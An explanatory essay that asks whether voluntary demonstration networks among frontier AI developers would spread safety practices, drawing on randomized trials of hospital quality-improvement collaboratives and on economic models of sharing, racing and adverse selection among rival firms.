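# Do voluntary demonstration networks spread safety practices across AI developers?

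## What a demonstration network is and how its effect can be measured

A voluntary demonstration network is a group of organizations that join by choice so that some can show a working practice to the others, who may then copy it. *Farm demonstration networks as learning environments* (Lox, Triste et al., 2026) describes agricultural demonstration networks as groups of farmers who advise one another on sustainable methods. Hospitals run a more tightly organized version, and the nuclear, chemical and aviation industries have long had similar arrangements. The same idea could apply to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. These companies are few, compete hard and keep much of their work secret. Their closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which some of them exchange safety information.

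The question is whether such a network causes safety practices to spread from organizations that have them to organizations that do not, a process researchers call diffusion. Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of such a network among AI developers. The evidence comes from other industries, and interpreting it requires attention to what the organizations in each study did and what researchers compared them with.

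Demonstrations can help spread practices that are hard to write down. EU CAP Network's *On-farm demonstrations for peer-to-peer learning & innovation* (2025), a background paper from the European Union's farm-policy forum, argues that much good farming practice is tacit and specific to a place, which makes it hard to codify and share. Farmers learn it by watching a neighbour and asking questions, and they may teach that neighbour at the next visit. The paper also warns that casual exchange between peers rarely leads to wide adoption without some structure, and that a badly run event can put farmers off a practice. Networks also depend on their hosts. The Polish Network of Demonstration Farms, for example, needs farmers who are willing to open their farms (EU CAP Network, 2025). Asking the same of an AI company is asking a lot, because its visitors would be its competitors.

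Standards bodies and audit schemes also aim to spread good practice, and they are easy to mistake for demonstration networks. A standards body writes down what organizations should do, and a firm can follow the text without meeting anyone. An audit scheme sends in an outsider to check what a firm does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. An auditor owes a conclusion to users, investors and insurers, whereas a host in a demonstration network has no obligation to outsiders and does not have to grade anyone.

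A company can make a public pledge without learning or changing anything. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish policies for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. METR's running index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not published one when METR compiled the index.

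### The quality-improvement collaborative

By far the most studied form of demonstration network is the quality-improvement collaborative, in which teams from several hospitals or clinics work on one problem for a limited time, meeting to compare results and testing changes between meetings. The usual template is the Breakthrough Series of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American nonprofit. Paul Batalden, one of the institute's founders, sketched the design in late 1994. According to the institute's *The Breakthrough Series* (2003), about 2,000 teams from 1,000 organizations had since taken part, in programmes that lasted 6 to 15 months and enrolled 12 to 160 teams.

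The institute first looks for a topic where ordinary practice lags behind sound evidence, where closing the gap would clearly raise quality and cut costs, and where a few organizations have already closed it. A collaborative therefore starts from an existing solution, and there is little reason to expect it to discover a new one.

The next step is to form a faculty of 5 to 15 people. Some know the science, and others are clinicians with unusually good results in their own practice. The clinicians are the demonstrators in the strict sense. The faculty sets aims and measures and assembles a "change package", a list of specific changes supported by evidence. Hospitals then apply to join. The institute has traditionally accepted every applicant that agrees to its conditions, which include having a team from several professions and senior leaders who will support it.

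The teams gather for three learning sessions, which traditionally last two days each. At the first, the faculty presents the change package and an adviser teaches the teams how to test a change. At the second and third, the teams learn more from one another, reporting what worked and what got in the way. Between sessions they go home for "action periods" and run small tests in a cycle the institute calls Plan-Do-Study-Act. A team might plan a new checklist for one ward, try it for a week, compare the numbers with what it expected, and then keep, alter or drop the checklist. Each team plots its measure over time on a run chart and files a monthly report that the other teams can read. The institute credits monthly targets and visible tracking with maintaining the pace and peer pressure.

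Collaboratives vary a good deal in how much of this they contain. Nadeem, Olin and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Components of Quality Improvement Collaboratives*, reviewed 24 articles on 20 controlled studies and identified fourteen components. Collaboratives reported six or seven of these on average, most commonly in-person sessions, Plan-Do-Study-Act cycles, multidisciplinary teams and data collection. Algurén, Nordin and colleagues (2019), in *In-depth comparison of two quality improvement collaboratives from different healthcare areas*, list the others, which include an expert panel, proof of commitment, calls between teams, web support, involvement of leaders, outside help with data and training for staff beyond the team.

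Algurén and colleagues compared two Swedish collaboratives. The heart failure programme ran for twelve months, with eight experts and eight days of meetings, and cost $166,000. The osteoarthritis programme ran for six months, with three experts and two days of meetings, and cost $32,000. Its teams reported no contact with one another between meetings, although the organizers had given them a mailing list. An overall finding about collaboratives averages over programmes this different. It also doesn't show which component produced an effect, since the model combines peer demonstration with expert teaching, measurement and a deadline. Nadeem and colleagues could not link any single component to better care, because the articles described the components too loosely.

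### Four levels of result

The effects of joining a network can count as results, but joining itself does not. These effects occur at four levels, which studies often conflate. With hand-washing, for example, hospital staff may *know* of a better routine because they saw it at another hospital. The hospital may then write the routine into its rules, which is *adoption on paper*. Nurses may consistently follow it, as observers or records can confirm, which is *implementation*. Patients may then catch fewer infections, which is the *reduction in harm* the routine was meant to achieve.

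A network can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Staff may learn a rule and then forget it because nobody enforces it. A network can also get every nurse to follow a routine that doesn't prevent infections. Nadeem and colleagues found that collaboratives had their clearest effects on what clinicians did and weaker effects on how patients fared.

Each level needs a different measure. Much of the research on farm demonstrations gauges success by participants' opinions of the event, which barely measure the level of knowing. For implementation, *How to study improvement interventions* (Portela, Pronovost and colleagues, 2015) recommends a process evaluation, in which researchers use interviews, direct observation and record review to find out whether people carried out the plan. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* (Kim, Schauer and Ciolino, 2025) similarly separates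 implementation outcomes, such as how faithfully staff deliver a treatment, from effectiveness outcomes, such as survival.

### Why members' progress proves little

Collaboratives tend to report impressive progress. In the institute's first one, on caesarean sections, half the organizations cut their rates by 10 to 25 percent within a year, and another 15 percent cut theirs by more. At Sewickley Valley Hospital in Pennsylvania, the median delay before scheduled surgery fell from 55 minutes to 25. There is no need to doubt such figures, but they compare members only with their own past, so they don't show what the same hospitals would have done without joining.

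Part of the progress may be due to a *selection effect*, a difference between members and non-members that existed before anyone joined. Organizations that apply to an improvement programme, staff it and get their leaders' support are probably improving anyway. Algurén and colleagues note that some interested teams withdrew for lack of commitment, and that several that stayed had already reached the programme's goals when it started.

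Another part may be *background trend*, improvement that would have happened without the network. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, describe it as a rising tide. They point out that people set up programmes, and studies of programmes, when concern about a problem is already high, which is also when everyone else starts working on it. In one of their cases, a Boston hospital introduced standard care pathways in 1993 to shorten stays after surgery. Stays shortened there, but also at neighbouring hospitals without the programme. The decline had begun at both the Boston hospital and its neighbours before the programme started, and the average American hospital stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.0 in 1999.

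*Spillover*, by contrast, hides a real effect. If outsiders learn of the practice from members and copy it, they improve too, and members no longer stand out. Chen and colleagues explain how to distinguish spillover from a rising tide. Spillover starts after the programme does and spreads from participants to the organizations they are being compared with, while a rising tide also improves organizations that never had any contact with the programme and may begin earlier.

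### A worked example

Suppose that a network forms around some safety practice. When it starts, 40 percent of the members carry out the practice, and two years later 70 percent do. Over the same two years the share among non-members goes from 40 to 62 percent. (All these numbers are invented.) The members gained 30 points, but 22 of those points also came to organizations outside. The estimate of the network's effect is the difference between the two gains:

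(70 − 40) − (62 − 40) = 30 − 22 = 8 percentage points.

This method is called difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the network, members would have gained the same 22 points as non-members and ended at 62 percent, leaving the gap between the groups unchanged. Researchers cannot check this assumption, known as parallel trends, directly because they cannot observe how members would have changed without the network. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (Renson and Westreich, 2025) argues that the assumption deserves no more automatic trust than those behind other observational studies, and that researchers should defend it case by case. It is easier to defend if the two groups had moved together for some years before the network began.

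The method also works only if members do not change in anticipation of the programme, a condition that is easily broken. Over time, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement asked teams to do more and more preparation before the first session, and a study that takes its baseline after that preparation will miss part of the effect.

The same four observed figures are compatible with very different truths.

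| What else is going on | Where members would have ended without the network | True effect on members |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; trends are parallel | 62% | +8 points |
| Members had already hired more safety staff before joining | 68% | +2 points |
| Non-members copied members, which accounts for 5 of their 22 points | 57% | +13 points |
| Members stopped publishing safety work openly and shared it only inside the network, which slowed everyone down | 72% | −2 points |

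Copying by non-members makes the estimate of a network's effect too small, and the estimate would be zero if the network's lessons reached every outsider at once. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) shows the same underestimation for policies whose benefits spill across a boundary. This is awkward for a demonstration network because copying by outsiders is the diffusion it hopes to produce.

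The error is worse in the last row, where the network harms members a little and non-members a lot (they reach 62 percent instead of 72), yet the calculation still gives a gain of 8 points. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) cites a 2006 proof that such mistakes are possible whenever analysts ignore spillovers. Existing methods that account for spillovers require the researcher to specify in advance how influence travels between organizations, which would be hard to do for companies that hire one another's staff and read one another's papers.

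When the two groups start at different rates, the estimate also depends on whether change is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In the example, both groups start at 40 percent. Suppose non-members instead start at 30 percent and rise to 52. They still gain 22 points, so the estimate is still 8 points. But their rate has also multiplied by 1.73. If members' rate had grown by the same ratio without the network, it would have reached 69.3 percent, which makes the network's effect less than one point. Renson and Westreich see no logical reason, in most cases, to prefer either scale.

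Real data resemble the invented example but are noisier. Chen and colleagues discuss a study of HIV clinics in a Breakthrough Series collaborative. The share of patients with the virus under control rose from 41 to 52 percent in member clinics and from 44 to 50 percent in the comparison group. The 5-point difference between these increases could have been due to chance (p = 0.18), and only 25 of the 40 comparison clinics had supplied enough data to be included.

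### Letting chance decide who joins

The surest way to avoid selection effects is to assign the programme at random. Because a network works on whole organizations, researchers randomize whole organizations, a design called a cluster randomized trial. Kim and colleagues give the example of a school trial that assigns classrooms, because one teacher can hardly use two methods on different pupils in the same room. In the simplest version, half the clusters get the programme and the other half carry on as usual over the same months, so that any background trend affects both groups alike.

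Randomizing whole hospitals requires a larger sample than randomizing individual patients, because patients in the same hospital resemble one another. The intracluster correlation (*ICC*) measures this resemblance on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, each patient counts as a separate piece of evidence, while at 1, a thousand patients from one hospital provide no more evidence than a single patient. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ICC*, where *m* is the number of patients per hospital. With 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.05, a trial needs about six times as many people.

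Hospitals often dislike being assigned to a control group. A stepped-wedge trial avoids this by giving the programme to every organization and randomizing only the start dates. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, accept this design where nothing better is possible but prefer a simpler trial with a separate control group. In a stepped-wedge trial, observations without the programme tend to come from earlier dates than observations with it, so analysts need a statistical model to separate the programme's effect from the background trend. A site may also start the programme before its assigned date.

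Neither design stops the control group from copying. Both can enrol only willing organizations, so they measure a network's effect on volunteers, not on firms well behind their peers that would never have applied.

There are also too few frontier labs for a randomized trial to persuade many people, whatever it found. If the twelve companies in METR's count were randomly divided into two groups of six, and three of the twelve were far ahead on safety, there would be a two in eleven chance that all three ended up in the same group.

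### Safety practices at a frontier lab

Safety practices at a frontier lab include testing a model before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with a cyberattack; securing the model's weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to run it; reporting incidents; and publishing a frontier safety framework, a policy for finding and managing severe risks from the company's most capable models. Outsiders can read the framework, though it can change over time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, which is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders can see much less of the other practices. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings, and that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks as the system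 changes.

Harm is even harder to observe. A hospital that wants to know whether its new routine works can count cases of pneumonia per 1,000 days on a ventilator and see whether the rate falls. The harms that frontier frameworks address are rare, and success means that a theft or an attack does not happen. Incident counts can even rise when practice improves, because a company that takes reporting seriously will find more to report. If each of twelve labs runs a 2 percent risk of a serious incident every year, and a practice would cut that risk to 1 percent, the chance that no lab has an incident over five years is about 30 percent without the practice and 55 percent with it. Either a clean record or a single incident would therefore be weak evidence about whether the practice worked.

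## The theory of why a lab would share or adopt a safety practice

A safety practice passes from one lab to another only if the lab that has it chooses to share it and a rival chooses to adopt it. A network can fail at either step, since a lab may demonstrate a test that no other lab wants to run, or withhold a method that its rivals would adopt.

### When sharing pays

Suppose that one of *n* labs has a practice the others lack, and that all the others will adopt it if they see it. Each rival that becomes safer is worth *e* to the lab but costs it *r* in competitive edge. Preparing the demonstration costs *c*. The lab's gain from sharing is then

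(*n* − 1)(*e* − *r*) − *c*.

Firms rarely profit from their rivals' good conduct, but *e* exists because labs share a reputation. An accident at one lab could frighten every lab's customers and bring regulation down on the whole industry, and a large enough accident would harm the other labs directly. The loss *r* arises because a demonstration can reveal how a lab trains its models, or because customers who chose the lab for its safety now have less reason to stay. The cost *c* covers engineers' time, removing secrets from the material, and legal advice on antitrust law.

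Suppose there are six labs, with *c* = 3 and *e* = 1 in arbitrary units. If *r* = 0.2, a lab that shares gains 5 × 0.8 − 3 = 1, so it shares. If *r* = 0.5, it would get 5 × 0.5 − 3 = −0.5, so it doesn't. But if the practice is worth 2 to each of the five adopters, sharing would have made the six labs better off by a total of 5 × 2 − 0.5 = 9.5. The rivals could make sharing worthwhile for the lab by paying it a little over 0.1 each, provided they could agree on a price for a practice they had not yet seen.

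With these numbers, if all five rivals adopt the practice, the lab gains by demonstrating it only when *r* is below 0.4. If the lab expects only three to adopt it, demonstrating it would lose the lab 0.6 even at *r* = 0.2. In an industry of three labs, the owner of the practice would lose by sharing even if *r* were zero, because two rivals are too few to justify the fixed cost. Joint safety research, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends as a way to avoid a race to the bottom, would help by dividing that cost among labs.

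Even a lab that would gain from sharing a practice may wait. If two labs have the same practice, each would rather the other demonstrated it. This kind of free-riding, where a lab benefits from what others share but contributes little or nothing, can also reduce the supply of new practices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two reasons to suspect that companies do too little exploratory safety research. The research has large upfront costs, and its benefits spill over to other firms.

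### Two models of rivals sharing security information

Economists began studying a similar problem around 2003, when the US government was encouraging companies to form Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, industry bodies where rivals could warn each other about cyberattacks and share defences. The two best-developed models lead to nearly opposite conclusions.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. A firm that shares information gives the other a fraction of the value of its own spending, at no cost to itself. A breach costs its victim a fixed amount, and neither firm gains or loses when the other suffers one. In the notation above, *e*, *r* and *c* are all zero, so the model leaves out the main reason to share and the obvious reasons not to.

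Suppose each firm would spend 10 on its own, and an industry body forces both to share half of what they learn. In the simplest version of the model, shared knowledge replaces a firm's own spending one for one. Each firm then cuts its spending to 6.67 and gets knowledge worth 3.33 from the other. Both stay as secure as before while spending a third less. Under other assumptions, sharing can make the firms more or less secure. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off, because the saving exceeds the extra expected loss.

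Gordon and colleagues then let each firm choose how much to share, and conclude that the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. When one firm shares more, the other spends less on its own security and so has less to share in return. The result is slightly weaker than they suggest, because under their formula a firm whose partner shares nothing neither gains nor loses by sharing, so it might share anyway. But even a small *r* or *c* would remove that possibility. The little data they had fit their conclusion. In a 2002 survey they cite, fewer than 10 percent of respondents said they notified one of the sharing centres after a security incident.

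One proposed remedy is to charge each firm for the other's actual losses, minus a fixed subsidy, so that each has reason to care about both firms' losses. This requires the industry body to know every member's potential losses and chance of a breach. Nobody has equivalent figures for rare accidents at frontier labs.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers to the analysis. Its two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then compete on price. A firm that shares risks having news of its own breaches leak and put off buyers. Sharing also makes its rival's product more attractive, but this helps the firm because a rival with stronger demand raises its price, which lets the firm raise its own. The firms share more when their products are closer substitutes, because price competition is then fiercer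 and they gain more from softening it. When one firm shares more, the other does too, and a firm that commits first shares more than it would if both decided at once.

All this holds only if sharing increases demand for the rival's product. If sharing reduces demand, the firms in the model share nothing. Free-riding can also return if shared information lowers the rival's cost on every unit it sells, because the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it. Even in the favourable case, firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society.

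How far the optimistic model applies to frontier labs depends on how they compete. Some of their customers worry about the safety of AI in general, and a demonstration that reassured those customers would help every seller. But a lab trying to build the most capable model first has little reason to want a rival's sales to grow, since the rival can spend the revenue on more computing power. Shared reputation is a real reason for labs to share safety practices, but the price effect is a much less convincing one in this industry.

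### When adopting pays

A safety practice that is free to copy may still be expensive to use. A lab that adopts a rival's pre-release test has to find the staff and chips to run it, and may have to postpone a launch to do so. Researchers call such burdens a *safety tax*. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines the term as whatever sacrifice, often of performance, may be needed to make a system safe, and points out that a higher tax gives developers more reason to go ahead unsafely.

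The size of the tax varies widely. In the experiments in *Safety Tax* (2025), extra training on two sets of safety examples made AI reasoning models' output less harmful but their reasoning less accurate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a technique with a smaller tax, which adds synthetic data to a model's initial training data. It requires no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A lab could learn either method from a free demonstration, but it would have much less reason to refuse the second.

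Customers sometimes cover the cost of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates don't fully compensate it for the value its safety work creates. The model covers ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. It also implies that a lab is easy to persuade to adopt the practices customers reward, but would most like to keep those same practices to itself.

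How much a time-consuming safety practice hurts a lab commercially depends on what its rivals do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for this effect, using a model in which three labs race for a commercial prize and each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 percent. If all three are level, each has a one in three chance of winning. A lab that falls one month behind the other two has a 31.7 percent chance, but if all three take the extra month, their chances stay the same.

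Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyse safety investment as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all invested in safety but each expects to do better by cutting corners. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their two-company version, a company invests in safety if it expects a higher payoff from investing than from not investing, given how likely it thinks the other is to invest.

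Suppose two rival companies each choose whether to invest in safety or cut corners. A company gets 3 if both invest, 0 if neither does, −2 if it invests alone, and 4 if only its rival invests. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to its rival investing. Investing is then worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, while cutting corners is worth 4*p*. Investing is worth less at every possible value of *p*, so the company will cut corners even if it is certain that its rival will invest. Now suppose a regulator or angry customers reduce the reward for exploiting a careful rival from 4 to 2. Cutting corners is then worth 2*p*, and the company will invest if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so.

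A demonstration network can raise *p*, because a company that has watched its rival run a safety test has more reason to believe that the rival runs it. In the first case, raising *p* would achieve nothing. Askell and colleagues list trust as one of five conditions that favour cooperation. The other four concern the payoffs: a large gain if everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small reward for exploiting others' restraint, and a large loss for everyone if nobody cooperates. A network has little influence over most of these. Askell and colleagues think liability, regulation and market pressure most plausibly explain why drug companies, which also want to reach the market early, have not raced to the bottom on safety.

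Askell and colleagues also give reasons to be less pessimistic. Companies that deal with one another repeatedly can reward cooperation and punish a failure to cooperate, which they could not do if they interacted only once. Being first may also matter less than labs suppose, since latecomers can often learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

### Can rivals restrain themselves?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models repeated dealings between two profit-seeking firms, which choose at every moment how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race, but if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and self-interest is enough to make them hold back. In between, either racing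 or restraint can be sustained, and the outcome may depend on what the firms expect of each other. A network would have most to offer in this middle range. The paper also finds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that starts racing can build up a lead before its rival responds.

Gan is more pessimistic. In Gan's model, each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates but gets the full advantage of arriving early, and one lab's restraint reduces risk much less than a rule that binds every lab. The results differ from Fudenberg and Koh's partly because Gan's labs choose a constant pace and stick to it, so none can threaten to speed up if another cheats, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed whenever they like. Real labs watch and respond to one another, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's approach, but they see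 only what their rivals choose to reveal.

Gan's model also suggests that a good practice could spread to every lab and still reduce risk by less than expected, because labs speed up when going fast becomes less dangerous. The calibration starts from a deliberately high 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A method that made each month of safety research 25 percent more productive would cut that to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace, but only to 66 percent once they sped up. The faster pace cancels about a quarter of the safety gain. These percentages describe a scenario and are not forecasts, but the direction of the effect is plausible, and a study that counted only how many labs had adopted the method would miss it.

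### Why the laggard matters most

A laggard, a developer whose safety practices are well behind those of its peers, has the most to learn but may be the least willing to spend the extra money and time that safety requires. It may be short of money and staff, or it may hope to catch up commercially by skipping steps that its rivals take.

Suppose five labs each have a 1 percent chance of a serious accident over some period, a sixth has a 10 percent chance, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.90, or 14.4 percent.

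| Change | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Halve the risk at each of the five careful labs | 12.2% |
| Halve the laggard's risk | 9.7% |

Even if the five careful labs eliminated their own risk, the joint risk would still be 10 percent. A network in which careful labs teach one another could therefore achieve high adoption but reduce the joint risk less than a single change at a lab that never attended.

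The calculation treats all accidents as equally bad, which makes the case for concentrating on the lab furthest behind on safety look stronger than it is. That lab may also be behind on capability, so its accidents may do less damage. The calculation also assumes that labs fail independently, which is questionable. If all six labs copied the same flawed method, they could fail together, and the quality of what the leaders teach would matter more.

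### Who joins a club

To reach companies with weak safety practices, a network has to attract them, but they may join to improve their reputation rather than their practices. Outsiders can see that a company is a member but not how it behaves, so membership helps most when a company has poor behavior to hide. This is adverse selection, the same problem an insurer faces when the people most eager to buy a policy are those most likely to claim.

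Suppose membership is worth 3 to a laggard that needs to improve its reputation, and 1 to a careful lab that people already trust. If joining takes staff time worth only 0.5 to each lab, both will join. If members must also carry out a demanding practice, the added burden may be just 0.2 for the careful lab, which already does most of the work, but 4 for the laggard. Then only the careful lab will join. Without this requirement, outsiders may eventually notice that membership means little. Once membership is worth less than 0.5 to the careful lab, that lab will leave, and the remaining members will be less careful on average.

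The condition protects the club's reputation by excluding the company whose improvement would reduce joint risk the most. Penalties for staying out, or for joining and doing nothing, would ease the dilemma, but a purely voluntary network can seldom impose them. Observers generally rate the American nuclear industry's safety body above Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and punish its members.

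The newest club of AI companies has some of the same features. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six firms signed a voluntary agreement with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Gan, the signers were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and the accord sets no penalties. Audits could in principle distinguish companies with strong safety practices from those with weak ones, but unless a bad result has consequences, they won't discourage companies from joining just to look responsible.

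### What the evidence should show if the theory is right

Organizations should be more willing to share with peers that don't compete with them. Hospitals in different cities and farmers who sell into a world market have a low *r*, so their networks should work better than networks of direct rivals. Results from them will therefore probably overstate how much frontier labs would share. Researchers have tested the effect of rivalry directly in an experiment with Chinese firms. Among AI companies, testing methods and warnings about attacks should circulate more freely than training techniques that also improve the product. Labs should be less willing to share when competition intensifies, and more willing after an accident that embarrasses the whole industry.

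Practices that take fewer resources should spread faster. A written policy takes much less work than months of testing, so labs should adopt practices on paper more often than they implement them, and the gap should be widest for practices that use the most time or computing power. Safety spending is a poor measure of success because the firms Gordon and colleagues describe spend less as a result of effective sharing.

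A rise in members' average safety may also mislead, because the least safe developers could stay away, or join only to look safe, and barely improve. Members of networks without entry conditions or penalties can be expected to be no safer than outsiders, and perhaps less safe. Networks backed by an inspector and a regulator should do better.

Most of these predictions assume that companies care only about profit. Askell and colleagues adopt this assumption as a worst case and don't believe it themselves. Engineers and doctors often take pride in showing colleagues good work, and some people at AI companies joined because they worry about safety. If close rivals shared costly, commercially valuable practices without outside pressure, that would be good evidence that such motives can outweigh the profit incentives behind these predictions.

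## Randomized trials of hospital collaboratives

Researchers have tested hospital collaboratives in cluster randomized trials since about 2000. Hospitals are a favourable setting for collaboratives because few members are direct rivals. In the best-known trials, hospitals that joined a collaborative usually changed some staff practices, but investigators seldom found better patient outcomes.

### A large change in practice

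Babies born very early often lack surfactant, a substance that keeps the air sacs of the lungs open. Doctors can give it through a breathing tube. By the late 1990s, reviews of the evidence indicated that giving it preventively to high-risk babies cut deaths and collapsed lungs by about 40 percent, and that early treatment worked better than late treatment. Yet in 1998, hospitals in the Vermont Oxford Network, a voluntary association of people who care for newborns, gave it in the delivery room to only 16.4 percent of very small babies. Collaboratives are meant to close gaps like this between evidence and practice.

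Horbar, Carpenter and colleagues (2004), in *Collaborative quality improvement to promote evidence based surfactant for preterm infants*, randomly assigned 114 of the network's North American hospitals to two groups of 57. In July 2000 each hospital in the first group received a confidential report comparing its use of surfactant with that of its peers. In September these hospitals sent teams of doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists to a workshop, where they reviewed the evidence, set their own aims and planned small tests of change. The faculty did not promote any particular guideline. Quarterly conference calls and an email list followed. The control hospitals received only the confidential reports that the network routinely sent its members.

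The investigators then looked at 6,039 babies born in 2001 after 23 to 29 weeks of pregnancy. The median time from birth to the first dose was 21 minutes in the collaborative hospitals and 78 minutes in the control hospitals. The share of babies treated in the delivery room was about 37 percentage points higher in the collaborative group. After adjustment for differences between babies and hospitals, the odds of treatment in the delivery room were 5.38 times as high in the collaborative group as in the control group, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.84 to 10.20. The odds of waiting more than two hours for a first dose were 0.35 times as high (interval 0.24 to 0.53).

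A background trend can't explain this change, because practice in the collaborative hospitals shifted in the last quarter of 2000, just after the workshop, while the control hospitals showed no significant change in 2000 or 2001. The control hospitals also belonged to the Vermont Oxford Network and received routine reports, so Horbar and colleagues tested the effect of adding an intensive programme to an existing network. Their result gives little reason to think that membership alone changes practice.

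The effect was smaller for babies transferred from other hospitals, because staff outside the programme cared for them in their first minutes. The odds of delivery-room treatment were 1.99 times as high in the collaborative group for these babies, compared with 6.16 times as high for babies born in the participating hospitals.

### Why deaths did not clearly fall

Horbar and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or collapsed lungs. But the trial was probably too small to detect the benefit that the change in practice could have produced, so this result is weaker evidence against the collaborative than it seems.

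The investigators had planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 16.8 to 12.8 percent. They assumed that the collaborative would bring delivery-room surfactant to 60 more babies in every hundred, and that the treatment would cut a baby's risk of death by 38 percent. Multiplying these figures gives the expected fall:

0.60 × 0.38 × 16.8 = 3.8 percentage points.

With the 37 extra babies per hundred that the programme actually reached, the same calculation gives an expected fall of 2.4 points. Even that may be too high, because more mothers were by then receiving steroids before birth, which also reduce deaths, and babies in ordinary care were getting surfactant sooner than they had in the original trials. If the treatment cut the risk by only 20 percent, the expected fall would be about 1.2 points.

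The trial's intracluster correlations help explain why practice is easier to change than survival. The correlation between patients of the same hospital was 0.31 for delivery-room surfactant but only 0.01 for death. Hospitals had strong habits about when to give the drug, which a workshop could change, but a baby's chance of dying depended far less on which hospital it was in.

One patient outcome improved. Severe bleeding in the brain was less common in the collaborative group (odds ratio 0.70, interval 0.56 to 0.87), although giving surfactant earlier had not been shown to prevent it. Horbar and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have improved their delivery-room teams in other ways while preparing to give surfactant sooner. The bleeding was one of several secondary outcomes, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

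Horbar ran the Vermont Oxford Network, and several co-investigators worked for it or had received money from it, which is a reason for some caution. However, the statistician analysed the main outcomes without knowing each hospital's group, and no hospital dropped out.

### Does a network add anything to a manual?

Sending hospitals written instructions for a practice is cheaper than running a collaborative. *Quality Improvement Projects Targeting Health Care–Associated Infections* (Speroff, Ely and colleagues, 2011) tested what a collaborative adds to written instructions. The study was done with the Hospital Corporation of America, a chain of hospitals mostly in the southern United States. It targeted two infections that patients catch in intensive care: bloodstream infections from catheters in large veins, and pneumonia in patients on ventilators.

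The trial randomly assigned 31 hospitals to a "virtual collaborative" and 30 to a toolkit group, which fell to 29 when the chain sold one. The toolkit hospitals received guidelines, fact sheets, standard forms for recording data and access to online seminars, then worked on their own. The collaborative hospitals, whose teams never met in person, also received individual coaching, an email list and monthly calls to discuss problems.

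In a survey after the 18-month programme, 83 percent of intensive care units in the collaborative group reported carrying out every recommended measure against bloodstream infections, compared with 64 percent in the toolkit group. The figures for pneumonia were 86 and 64 percent. Both differences could be due to chance (p = 0.13 and p = 0.06), but the groups differed more clearly on some individual practices. For instance, 86 percent of the collaborative units said they had introduced a pneumonia checklist, compared with 52 percent of the toolkit units (p = 0.007).

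These are managers' own reports, so they are weaker evidence than Horbar and colleagues' data on individual babies. Managers who had spent a year and a half on monthly calls about checklists may have felt some pressure to report having one. On the other hand, only 66 percent of toolkit hospitals answered the survey, compared with 87 percent of collaborative hospitals. If the hospitals that didn't answer had done the least, the real gap was wider than reported.

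Infections did not fall in either group. Across all the hospitals, bloodstream infections went from 2.42 to 2.73 per 1,000 catheter days, and pneumonia from 3.97 to 4.61 per 1,000 ventilator days. Neither change was significant, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

The median hospital's rate of bloodstream infection was 2.27 at the start, 1.18 after a year and 2.23 after eighteen months. A hospital chain that measured only the first year could have announced that its programme had halved infections, and both the toolkit and the collaborative would have seemed to work.

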